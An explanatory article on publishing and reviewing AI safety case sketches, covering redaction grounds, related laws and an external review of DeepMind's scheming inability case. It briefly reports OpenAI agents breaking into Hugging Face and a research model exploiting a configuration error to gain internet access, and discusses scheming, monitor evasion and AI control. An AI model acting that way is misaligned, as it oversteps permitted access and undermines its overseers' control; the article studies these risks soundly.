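# Publishing and inspecting AI safety case sketches that rest on sensitive work

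## Safety case sketches and why some cannot be published whole

A safety case is a document in which a developer argues, step by step and with evidence, that its system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and autonomous driving write them, usually before a large decision such as whether to build, buy or license something. The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company looks for faults in it, and the decision-maker, such as a board or regulator, reads the result. Since about 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have been working out how to make safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

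*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces safety cases to the energy, petrochemical and transport industries. Showing that a plant was safe in those industries once meant showing that its design followed the rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics turned against that approach because it gave developers little reason to work out for themselves what might go wrong. Under a safety case, the system counts as unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. Critics of safety cases complain that a good one is so hard to write and review that the document can falsely reassure people. Evidence that safety cases work is thin, although most practitioners think they do.

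*Safety cases at AISI*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in August 2024, takes its definition of a safety case from the Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56. Under the standard, a developer must back a structured argument with a body of evidence, and together they must make a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" for the system's safety in a particular use and setting. Redaction conflicts with the requirement that the case be comprehensible, because readers cannot understand a redacted step.

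Academic definitions of a safety case qualify the word "safe". Buhl and colleagues write "safe enough", and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses "acceptably safe". The qualified wording is more accurate for AI, but the developer then has to state how much risk is acceptable.

### A small example

Buhl and colleagues illustrate the parts of a safety case with an imaginary chatbot that anyone with a free online account can use. Simplified, the case has this shape:

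- The claim is that the chatbot does not pose unacceptable risk. They define unacceptable risk as a chance of one in ten million or more, per year, of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.
- The argument is that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried. Experts have worked out which capabilities would be dangerous and drawn a red line for each, and the model does not cross any of them.
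- The evidence includes the record of that expert consultation, a report on the capability tests with the test script attached, a report from outside testers who attacked the system, and a forecast of how much better the model might get after release.

Researchers call this an inability argument, and it holds only within its stated scope. The example leaves a margin for, among other things, a year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software around the model. Once that margin is used up, the developer must write a new case.

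A critic could object that the experts may have missed a dangerous capability, or that the testers may have prompted the model badly and measured less than it can do. A specific doubt that would break a step of the argument if it held is a defeater. To raise the second doubt seriously, the critic has to know how the testers prompted the model, so the claim and the argument alone are not enough. Buhl and colleagues offer the example only as an illustration and do not vouch for a real case built this way.

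### What AISI wanted in August 2024

AISI did not think that anyone could yet write a full safety case for the systems that worried it most. The models of 2024 were not capable of something like causing irreversible loss of human control, so tests showing this were sufficient. Developers would need other kinds of argument for much more capable models. All of those arguments depended on open research questions, so anyone writing such a safety case would have to assume the results of experiments that nobody had run.

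The institute's answer was the safety case sketch, a provisional or partial case that sets out the expected argument and evidence, with some details guessed. In a later AISI post, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe sketches as best guesses at an argument for a particular system, and safety case templates as rough arguments that a developer can fill in for its own system. Removing the references to the chatbot from the inability argument above, and leaving blanks for the red lines and the test results, would turn it into a template.

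AISI wanted sketches to go into detail even where that meant "significant guessing", because it thought people could find flaws more easily in a detailed account of part of a safety case than in a high-level argument. Its example concerns AI control, the practice of containing a model that might be working against its developer. If a red team (people paid to attack a system) tries to break the containment and fails, how reassuring that is depends on where the model is running, which control mechanisms surround it, and what the red team was allowed to do, including whether it could keep refining its jailbreak attempts. Critics can look for flaws in these details only if the sketch specifies them, rather than just claiming that "red-teaming will provide assurance".

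A sketch full of guessed details applies to fewer systems than a template does, and a wrong guess may mean it applies to none. AISI therefore expected to need both templates, which cover more systems, and sketches, which go into more detail.

AISI planned to publish safety case sketches because researchers disagreed widely about, for instance, whether capable models would try to subvert safety measures and whether people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. It saw public discussion of possible safety cases as a way to scrutinise and improve them. Its first aim was therefore "published safety case sketches that can be inspected and built upon by anyone", including companies, academics and civil society.

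The second aim was for collaborations too sensitive for that. For these, AISI would arrange for several parties with different expertise to evaluate and inspect the work, and would "lift out components and lessons suitable for wider publication". AISI described this plan in one sentence of the post and did not explain who would choose the inspectors, what they would see, or who would decide whether a component was suitable.

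The list of partners suggests that some of AISI's collaborations were sensitive from the start. AISI's post promised open inspection where possible but did not name three of the six partners. Two were frontier AI labs with which AISI had begun work, and the third was an organisation working on automated AI safety. The named partners were Apollo Research, which was working on evaluations that use interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings); Redwood Research, on AI control and the associated threat models; and the Centre for the Governance of AI, on types of evidence.

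### What has come out since

By December 2025 the list on the AI Security Institute's *Safety Cases* page had five entries:

- *Safety case template for frontier AI: A cyber inability argument* (12 December 2024), by Goemans, Buhl, Schuett and colleagues, applies the inability argument to cyberattacks.
- *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (28 January 2025), by Korbak, Clymer, Hilton and colleagues, takes up the control problem from the August post. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research is one of the co-authors.
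- *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety* (10 February 2025), by Hilton, Buhl, Korbak and Irving, is a general paper on how developers can use safety cases to carry out their own safety policies.
- *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (6 May 2025), by Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, concerns a training method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge.
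- *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse* (5 June 2025), by Clymer, Weinbaum, Kirk and colleagues, deals with the defences that stop people from putting a model to harmful use.

These papers serve the first of AISI's aims well. But none of them ties its argument to a named commercial model, which is presumably part of the reason they could be published in full. A sketch of an invented deployment doesn't reveal anyone's secrets. Publishing in full becomes harder when a developer replaces the guesses with facts about a real deployment.

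### The conflict between inspection and secrecy

If the imaginary chatbot were real, Buhl and colleagues would want its safety case to specify the model's architecture and training process, which competitors would like to know. The case should also describe the safeguards, including an AI assistant that flags violations of the usage policy to staff, and a precise enough description would help an attacker evade that assistant. If one of the red lines concerned biological weapons, the test script might contain questions useful to someone developing them, along with the model's better answers. The details that expose trade secrets, security weaknesses or dangerous knowledge can also be the ones an inspector most needs.

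A developer also cannot simply publish the argument and withhold the evidence. Much of the evidence in AI safety is negative, meaning that someone looked for a failure and did not find one. AISI observed that such evidence deserves trust only if there is a positive argument that the search was reliable, for example that the red team had both the skill and the incentive to succeed. A reader who learns only that "external experts found no critical failures" cannot tell whether the test was hard or easy. To judge that, the reader would need to know how long the team had, which attacks it tried and how close it came, but an attacker could use the same details to work out where nobody has looked yet.

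Not every safety case has to be public. In the later AISI post, Buhl and colleagues thought safety cases were most useful, for the time being, for decisions inside companies. They could imagine developers one day sharing them with third parties and publishing them "in some format", much as developers already publish test results. The choice of format could wait as long as safety cases were voluntary drafts about future systems.

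### OpenAI's training guidelines and what followed

The issue became harder to put off in the autumn of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

OpenAI set out a new position in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, while the pause was still on. The document concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier run of this kind. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and conceded that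 matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines leave out internal and external deployment.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI issues AI training safety guidelines"), published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure more fully. After the training team writes its case, a different team member writes a dissent report that looks for flaws and independently assesses the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can read the document, and auditors get enough access to check its contents. The public instead gets the findings of investigations into serious incidents, after those investigations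 have ended. By this account, the guidelines come much closer to AISI's second aim than to its first.

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought that implementing the whole list would put the field "miles ahead" of where it stood, but would not amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI.

Training resumed on 1 October, three days after the guidelines appeared. OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The newspaper attributes the restart to tighter security and a block on internet access, and does not mention a safety case for the resumed runs. On 18 November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases, and that a model now needs a safety review before it can move from research to internal use, or from internal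 use to release. On 30 November, it proposed that developers across the industry should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

A demonstration needs an audience that can check it, and by then OpenAI had begun to let outside assessors in. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November, names four: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI's description of their work as "complementing our safety cases". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, they may see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. A real safety case rests on this kind of material, which a company would be least willing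 to post on its website.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". OpenAI can withhold information from the team on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and it chooses which staff the team may speak to. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) takes these limits as proof that the exercise is not independent. Apollo did obtain the right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work in public.

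## Deciding what to withhold and from whom

OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo's team on grounds that include security and intellectual property, and withholding on each of these grounds protects against different people. A rival company would like to know how OpenAI trains its models but has little use for a way around OpenAI's monitors, and the opposite is true of a criminal. If a developer marks both kinds of information only as "confidential", it will hide each from people who could safely read it. So before anyone writes a public version of a sketch, someone should record why each withheld item is secret, because the reason determines who can still see it.

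### Five reasons for secrecy, one of them bad

Trade secrets are the developer's own commercially sensitive information, such as a training method. Releasing them harms the developer by helping its competitors, so almost anyone without ties to a competitor can read them under a confidentiality agreement. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a menu of practices for AI companies, suggests giving such information to government, which could share it with the industry in aggregated or anonymised form. Competition law is another reason not to show trade secrets to competitors. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, argues that publishing commercial information or giving it to a government should raise no competition concerns, but that a private exchange between competitors may.

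Security is a reason to withhold the details of a defence, such as how a monitor works, where the company stores its model, or which jailbreak still succeeds. Attackers could use these details to harm users, the public and the company. The right readers are people who can test or repair the defence, including government security agencies and sometimes a rival whose product has the same flaw. This reason often expires, because a flaw is much less sensitive once the developer has fixed it. The UK government also said that developers should redact information that exposes a model's vulnerabilities, except when publishing it would help enough in reducing the risk.

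An information hazard is true information that would help someone cause harm if released, such as a test question about making a pathogen more infectious, together with a good answer. The harm would fall on strangers, and a lawsuit over a broken confidentiality agreement would not protect them. Their protection depends on how few people read the material and how carefully those people store it. The readers should be vetted specialists in the relevant danger, so a biosecurity expert at a competing company may be a better choice than a member of the developer's own board.

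Duties to third parties arise when the developer has promised secrecy to someone else, such as a data supplier, an outside tester with private tests, or an expert who spoke on condition of anonymity. Martinez (2025), writing about California's AI transparency law, notes that developers typically license other firms' proprietary information under non-disclosure agreements and then have to reconcile those agreements with the law's disclosure duties. The developer has to ask the third party for permission to disclose, and it would do better to ask before signing, when it can still write an exception for regulators and safety reviewers into the contract.

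Embarrassment is not a valid ground for withholding information. A failed test or an ignored warning may damage a developer's reputation, but only because readers learn something true that bears on how far they should trust the developer. Developers seldom give embarrassment as their reason, however. Belfield gives a likely case. Companies have often claimed that their training datasets are commercially sensitive, and some have paid for data that rivals lack, but critics allege that openness would also reveal scraped copyrighted material and supply evidence for lawsuits. A useful test is whether the developer would withhold the same kind of fact if it were flattering. A company that advertises 2,000 hours of red-teaming on one model is not protecting a trade secret when it withholds the figure of 40 hours for the next as sensitive.

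### Sorting the items

The first step is to divide the sketch into items small enough that a single decision about who may see each one can cover all of it. "The red-team report" is too large, since it contains the testers' names, their working hours, their prompts and perhaps a working attack. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes rules for sorting the information that the British and American AI safety institutes might share with counterparts abroad. She concedes that her categories are too general and that finer ones would leave fewer cases marked "unclear".

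For each item, the developer then asks four questions:

1. Whom would release harm, and who would do the harm? The answer should name one of the four valid grounds. If the only victim is the developer's reputation, the item goes out.
2. Is the information already public? Belfield considers companies that want to hide the energy source of a computing cluster, and observes that outsiders can often identify it from satellite data. Secrecy of that sort costs readers something and protects little. Some caution is still in order, because a tidy compilation of scattered public facts can save an attacker weeks of work.
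3. Does a claim depend on it? This is the question of materiality, whether the withheld information could change a reader's conclusion about a claim. If it could not, leaving the item out costs the reader little. If it could, someone outside the company needs to see it.
4. Would a less specific version serve? A range can replace a figure, and a type of attack can replace the attack itself.

The last question is easy to abuse, because a developer can nearly always offer a vaguer version. Belfield suggests that a company could state publicly whether it considers its security good enough to meet its commitments, and tell only its home government which level it has reached on the five-level scale from RAND, a research organisation. This protects the company's defences well, but the public learns only the company's own opinion of its security. A less specific version is good enough if readers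 can still use it to test the claim. Otherwise, the developer should count the item as withheld.

The answers lead to one of three decisions: release as written, release in altered form, or show to reviewers only. The developer should log each decision, the reason for it, the intended readers and a review date. The review date matters because the right decision can change. Thurnherr, for example, puts the results of pre-release tests in her most restricted tier until the model is released, and in the middle tier after that.

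Someone also has to check what the released items reveal in combination. Belfield observes that outsiders can estimate how capable a model will be by combining the length of its training run, the computing power and the size of the dataset. He sees this as a reason to publish all three, since inconsistent figures would prompt questions. A company could equally worry that three figures, each harmless alone, would together reveal a trade secret.

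The UK government proposed that an independent panel of experts from several disciplines oversee decisions about what to withhold, and warned that overly strict criteria produce "excessive opacity". A small developer may not be able to maintain a standing panel, but it can at least make sure that the person whose test went wrong does not make the final decision on whether the test is secret.

### An invented example with 20 items

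Everything in this example is made up, including the proportions. A developer plans to offer Heron, a small coding model, as a paid online service. Its sketch makes a cyber inability argument: Heron cannot give an unskilled attacker significant help in breaking into a company's network, because it fails at the tasks such an attack requires. Outside testers ran Heron on public benchmarks and 40 private tasks. The developer divides the sketch into 20 items. It releases 11 as written and 5 in altered form, and shows the other 4 only to reviewers.

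| Item | Ground considered | Who sees what |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | None | Public, as written |
| Deployment setting and the 12 months covered | None | Public, as written |
| Level of harm that counts as unacceptable | None | Public, as written |
| Profiles of likely attackers | Information hazard; rejected, because public reports describe them | Public, as written |
| Reasoning from failed tasks to inability | None | Public, as written |
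| Names of the outside testers | Duty to the testers, who agreed to release | Public, as written |
| Testers' hours and budget | None | Public, as written |
| Scores on public benchmarks | None | Public, as written |
| Safety margin for better prompts and tools | None | Public, as written |
| Account of a failed first round of tests | Embarrassment; rejected | Public, as written |
| Result on the private tasks: 1 of 40 solved | Disputed | Public, as written |
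| Testers' prompts and tools | Information hazard | Public gets the types of technique and their effect on scores |
| Computing power for training | Trade secret | Public gets a range |
| Licensed training data on security | Duty to the supplier | Public gets the type and amount, without the supplier's name |
| Descriptions of the private tasks | Information hazard | Public gets the skill each task tests and how long it takes a professional |
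| Comments from consulted experts | Duty to the experts, who want anonymity | Public gets paraphrases without names |
| Private task files with solutions | Information hazard | Cyber specialists |
| Transcript of the solved task | Information hazard | Cyber specialists |
| Unfixed flaw in the block on customers retraining Heron | Security | Security testers and a government agency; public after the repair |
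| Internal data behind the safety margin | Trade secret | Academics without ties to competitors |

The four items for reviewers go to different people. The academics who check the safety margin don't need the attack transcript, and the cyber specialists don't need the trade secrets.

The developer publishes the account of the failed first round unedited. This is an easy decision, but a real company might well get it wrong. A configuration error had cut Heron off from its tools for two days, so its scores were too low. The testers noticed and started again. The communications staff would like to drop the story because the final results are sound. But publishing it would harm only the developer's reputation, and the claim depends on the episode. A team that made one such error may have made a smaller one without noticing, and a critic who doesn't know about the first won't think to ask about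 a second.

Deciding what to publish about the testers' prompts and tools is harder. The testers built software that let Heron run code and retry after a failure, which raised its score on a public benchmark from 11 to 24 per cent. An attacker could copy the prompts and software, but readers need some description of them to judge whether the testers prompted Heron well enough. The UK government has said that reporting summary results of dangerous-capability tests may be good, while publishing the detailed techniques for drawing out those capabilities may be harmful. The developer therefore publishes the types of technique, the number of attempts per task, and the scores with and without the software. Outsiders can compare the testers' effort with that in other published tests, although they cannot rerun the tests on Heron.

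The safety margin is based on internal data about how much new prompts and tools raised the scores of the developer's earlier models in the year after release. No public source contains this data, and publishing it would reveal to competitors which of the company's unreleased tools work best. But the claim depends on it, because if the data is wrong, the margin may be too small. The developer first tries a less specific version, a graph with no numbers on its axes, but drops it because the graph would look like evidence and no one could check it. Instead, the public sketch states that the margin rests on withheld data, and two academics examine the data under a confidentiality agreement.

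The company's staff disagree about whether to publish the result on the private tasks. An early draft predicted that Heron would solve none of the 40, and it solved one. The head of security calls the result an information hazard because attackers would learn from it that Heron is worth trying. The head of testing suspects that the motive for withholding it is embarrassment. The solved task was to take over an outdated server through a well-known flaw. Free tools already automate that attack, so a criminal would gain very little from the news. The main claim, however, depends directly on the result. Replacing the figure with "a small number of tasks" would protect nobody, and readers couldn't tell whether it meant one or six. The company publishes the figure and treats the transcript as a separate item for specialists.

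The head of security would have had a much better argument if Heron had found a new flaw. Even then, the developer could have published the count without saying what the task was. Many such disputes arise because people treat a fact and its details as one item.

### What laws and codes allow

No rule in California, New York or the EU mentions safety case sketches by name, but the rules on related documents show which reasons for secrecy lawmakers accept and what they ask for in return.

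The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, including how much outside evaluators were involved. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

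A developer may redact these published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The published version must then "describe the character and justification of the redaction", as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and the developer must keep the unredacted information for five years. A developer may not redact information merely because it is embarrassing or because a contract with a third party requires secrecy, unless another law protects the information covered by the contract. Martinez adds that the right to redact covers only published documents.

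Because the redaction rule applies to "summaries", a developer can avoid it by never putting an awkward detail into its summary. It has then redacted nothing and has nothing to justify. The obstacle is a separate clause that prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. On a plain reading, that clause also covers a sketch that a developer publishes voluntarily about a real frontier model. If such a model had solved one private task in 40, a large developer that wrote "the model failed our private tests" could face a penalty of up to one million dollars per violation.

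SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from public-records requests. The bill's public disclosure requirements originally covered internal-use assessments, but later changes removed them, according to a California Legislature analysis.

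New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely follows California's SB 53. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaced the original text and added a redaction clause that matches SB 53 almost word for word, with the same grounds, duty to explain and five-year retention period. The New York law is slightly stricter, since the public framework must describe the developer's practices "in detail" and a repeat violation can bring a three-million-dollar penalty. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 and that they take effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) still gave that effective date in the summer. In December 2026, developers are therefore preparing for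 a law that does not yet bind them, and the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to add rules.

The bill that the legislature first passed let the Attorney General see the unredacted safety protocol on request and required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amendment's new redaction clause requires the developer to keep the full text but gives no one the right to read it. The Attorney General could presumably demand it in a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to sue.

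The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, takes a different approach. It requires a developer that signs it to write a Model Report, similar to a safety case, on the risks of its model and why they are acceptable. The AI Office, the Commission's regulator for such models, must receive the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer may send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim one at once. The office can also ask for detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards. A developer that signs the Code therefore cannot use trade secrecy as a reason to withhold this information from the office.

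The public gets much less, because developers publish only a summarised version of the report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove whatever would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The measure does not require them to mark or justify what they removed, which makes it weaker than California's rule on this point. The Code is voluntary, and according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page, the safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. Providers can show they comply with the underlying AI Act in other ways. The rules took effect in August 2025, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement.

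The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024, are looser still. In Commitment VII, which Belfield quotes, the companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out their other commitments, except where this would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree "disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share more detailed information that they cannot publish with "trusted actors", such as their home governments. Belfield stresses that commercial sensitivity alone is not enough under this wording, because the company has to weigh it against the benefit to the public. But the company makes this judgment itself, and the commitment does not say that it must publish its reasons.

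### Which way to lean when the answer is unclear

The four questions do not settle whether to publish the exact figure for Heron's training compute. The developer cannot show that the figure would help a competitor much, and readers cannot show that the main claim depends on it. The decision therefore depends on whether the default is to publish unless someone shows harm or to withhold unless someone shows a benefit. The public sketch gives a range as a compromise.

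Belfield leans towards publication. He examines eight kinds of information that a company could release before a training run, from the run's dates to its security measures, and argues that disclosure would be little burden because companies already hold all of it. He thinks releasing most of the eight would substantially benefit the public. Training dates, for example, would let schools and job centres prepare. He thinks companies are unlikely to object to naming their evaluators in advance, since they name them afterwards anyway. For five of the eight, however, he ends by saying that costs and benefits must be weighed and does not say how, so a company could agree with his whole paper and still keep its training dates secret.

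Thurnherr is more cautious. Her flowchart covers information that already looks beneficial to share. The institute shares it with the international network if it isn't proprietary and a leak couldn't advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. If the information clearly fails either condition, the institute withholds it from the network for now, but might still share it with a single trusted ally. Anything unclear is decided case by case "according to domestic priorities", so her framework has no default for the hard cases either. These include detailed evaluation methods, because the techniques that reveal a dangerous capability could also help someone misuse it.

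Part of her caution is specific to safety institutes, which pass on other people's secrets and may stop receiving volunteered information if companies stop trusting them. A developer deciding what to withhold from its own sketch does not have that problem. Her worry about leaks applies to developers too, since nobody can recall a published document, and the harm from an information hazard may be impossible to prove until someone has used it.

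On the other hand, it is unfair to ask outsiders to show the benefit of information they have never seen. The developer knows what the information contains and may gain from withholding it, so the developer is much better placed to carry the burden of proof.

A single default for a whole sketch seems a mistake, because the worry about leaks is strongest for information hazards and live security flaws, while the worry about self-interest is strongest for trade secrets. A developer should publish commercial details unless it can name the harm, and hold back possible hazards until a specialist has cleared them. How strongly it favours publication should also depend on who else has the full text. In the EU, a developer that signed the Code has at least sent the AI Office any passage missing from the public summary. The redaction clauses in California and New York do not require anyone outside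 the company to read what it blacked out, so outside scrutiny there depends more on the public version.

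## Writing a public sketch that outsiders can check

Heron's developer could only release or withhold what someone had already written down. If a sketch never names the decision it supports, an outsider who reads everything public still can't tell whether the argument is strong enough for that decision. Watching some outsiders try to check a case makes it easier to work out what they need.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month effort to find flaws in a safety case that Google DeepMind published in May 2025 for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. The reviewers worked almost entirely from public documents, so the places where they got stuck are a good guide to what a public text has to contain.

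### DeepMind's argument and its reviewers

As the reviewers describe it, DeepMind argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which avoids the harder job of proving that the model's aims are good. The argument has two branches:

- Severe harm takes two abilities. A misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and it would need at least basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows relevant facts about itself and its setting and can use them. DeepMind cites published research and its own threat modelling.
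- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. DeepMind cites tests on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real danger.

The logic is valid. If severe harm requires both stealth and awareness, and the model lacks at least one of them, then the model cannot cause severe harm. But the argument depends heavily on the premise that both abilities are required. If either one were enough for severe harm, DeepMind would have to show that Gemini lacked both.

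Six people did the review, each working about one day a week, for a total of roughly four person-months. They came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London, and some had never worked on safety cases before. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, unlike in METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

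The team used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases until no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Members first read the case alone and listed their doubts, so that they would not influence one another. The team then checked the scope and the logic, drew its own model of the system, and worked out for itself how the system could cause harm. It also weighed the test results and wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the developer has not established its conclusion. Throughout, the reviewers deliberately tried to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, to offset the authors' wish to show that it was safe.

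### What the reviewers could test

The team listed 20 defeaters and labeled ten of them as ones DeepMind had already named, such as the possibility that an AI agent could act too fast for human overseers. When a developer publishes its own doubts, critics can spend more time on doubts it missed.

Two of the new defeaters are reasons to doubt that a model needs both situational awareness and stealth to do harm. A model without situational awareness might receive everything it needs to know in its prompt, and one without stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight or do harm openly with the approval of the people around it. The reviewers therefore recommended that DeepMind show that a model lacks both abilities, rather than just one.

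They also looked for counterexamples to the premise behind DeepMind's demand for top human-level stealth, which is that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed erroneous code that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, privileged access and a failure of ordinary controls were enough to cause the harm without any stealth.

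CrowdStrike is a much better example than Knight Capital, whose loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both events were accidents, so DeepMind could reply that one undetected error does not mean a saboteur could rely on the same gap. But the premise as worded covers any harm by supervised people, and CrowdStrike contradicts it.

The published details of the tests were just as useful, because a reader told only that DeepMind had run 16 tests would have thought the evidence much stronger than it was. Eleven of the tests measured situational awareness, but nine of those checked the same thing, whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. They thought only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support, one on covering up traces and one on evading a monitor.

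The team weighed a test result E as evidence for a claim C by asking how much more probable E would be if C were true than if it were false, which is the ratio P(E | C) / P(E | not C). A ratio near one means the result is little evidence either way. A model that lacks awareness will probably fail a configuration task, but so will an aware model that is bad with tools, so failure is only modest evidence of missing awareness. The reviewers gave no numbers because the estimates would be highly subjective and the tests overlap. They judged the results to be moderate evidence that Gemini lacked the two abilities on these tasks, and only weak evidence that it lacked them in deployment. The two team members who did this work found the exercise valuable but its outputs "not directly useful".

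Outsiders can also check citations. DeepMind cited a paper by Ngo and colleagues to show that severe harm requires situational awareness. The reviewers found that the paper also describes alignment failures that don't require it.

### What they could not judge

DeepMind's paper does not define severe harm. Elsewhere, DeepMind had described it as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers therefore had to set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Anyone who sets a different threshold may reach a different verdict on the same evidence.

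They also couldn't tell whether the case covered the bare model or the model together with its tools, memory and monitors. They drew a diagram of a realistic deployment with eleven components, and DeepMind's tests covered only one of them, the language model at the core. DeepMind also didn't make the setting clear, since "internal deployment" could mean Google DeepMind alone or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use.

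DeepMind did not publish a criticality analysis, which engineers use to decide how rigorous the rest of a safety case must be. Such an analysis covers how severe the harm could be, how many people and systems are exposed to it, and whether anyone could control it once it began. The reviewers did their own and concluded that DeepMind's case needed a very high standard of rigour, but they could not compare their analysis with DeepMind's reasoning.

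Finally, the reviewers couldn't establish what the case was for. Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card cites it, while DeepMind's safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision. That is harsh if DeepMind only meant to publish research, but DeepMind could have stated the case's purpose in one sentence.

Very little of the missing material was obviously secret. Defining severe harm or saying whether "internal" includes the rest of Google would reveal nothing to a competitor. The reviewers acknowledge that DeepMind may well have had private hazard analyses, but their biggest difficulties came from gaps that DeepMind could probably have filled without revealing anything sensitive.

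The review also came late, eleven months after the case. DeepMind had extended the case's conclusion to the model's immediate successors within four months. The reviewers noticed many of the problems on first reading, and they say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents before going further. A developer that wants useful criticism should fill the obvious gaps before it publishes.

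### A checklist for the public text

Barrett and colleagues end with a long list of what developers should provide. They accept that internal infrastructure layouts, sensitive monitor implementations, security configurations and proprietary test assets may need to stay restricted. The table condenses their list, and its right-hand column applies these four exceptions and the valid grounds for secrecy described earlier.

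| What the sketch should state | What may stay secret |
|---|---|
| The decision it supports, and whether it justifies that decision or only explores a method | Nothing |
| The main claim, including which harms it covers and how large they must be | Nothing |
| The model version and the system's boundary, including tools, memory, monitors and human overseers | Infrastructure layouts |
| Who will use the system, for what, and with how much autonomy, access and oversight | Security configurations |
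| Each step from claim to evidence, with its assumptions | Nothing |
| Known hazards and routes to harm, with causes and severity | Steps that would guide an attacker |
| Criticality: severity, exposure and controllability | Nothing |
| How the developer tested: types of task, pass marks and the reasons for them, human baselines, efforts to draw out the model's abilities | Prompts, task files and other test assets |
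| Why results on the tasks should carry over to the real setting | Nothing |
| Signs that the controls worked as described, including failures and near misses | Monitor code and sensitive logs |
| Known defeaters, the remaining risk, why the developer accepts it, and the weakest step | Details of unfixed flaws |
| How long the case holds and what would end it sooner | Nothing |
| For each withheld item, that it exists, what it supports and who can see it | The item itself |

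Six of the 13 rows require no secret information. For the other seven, the developer can publish a plain description and withhold the details. Heron's developer would find gaps here, because none of its 20 items states the decision at stake or lists the company's own doubts.

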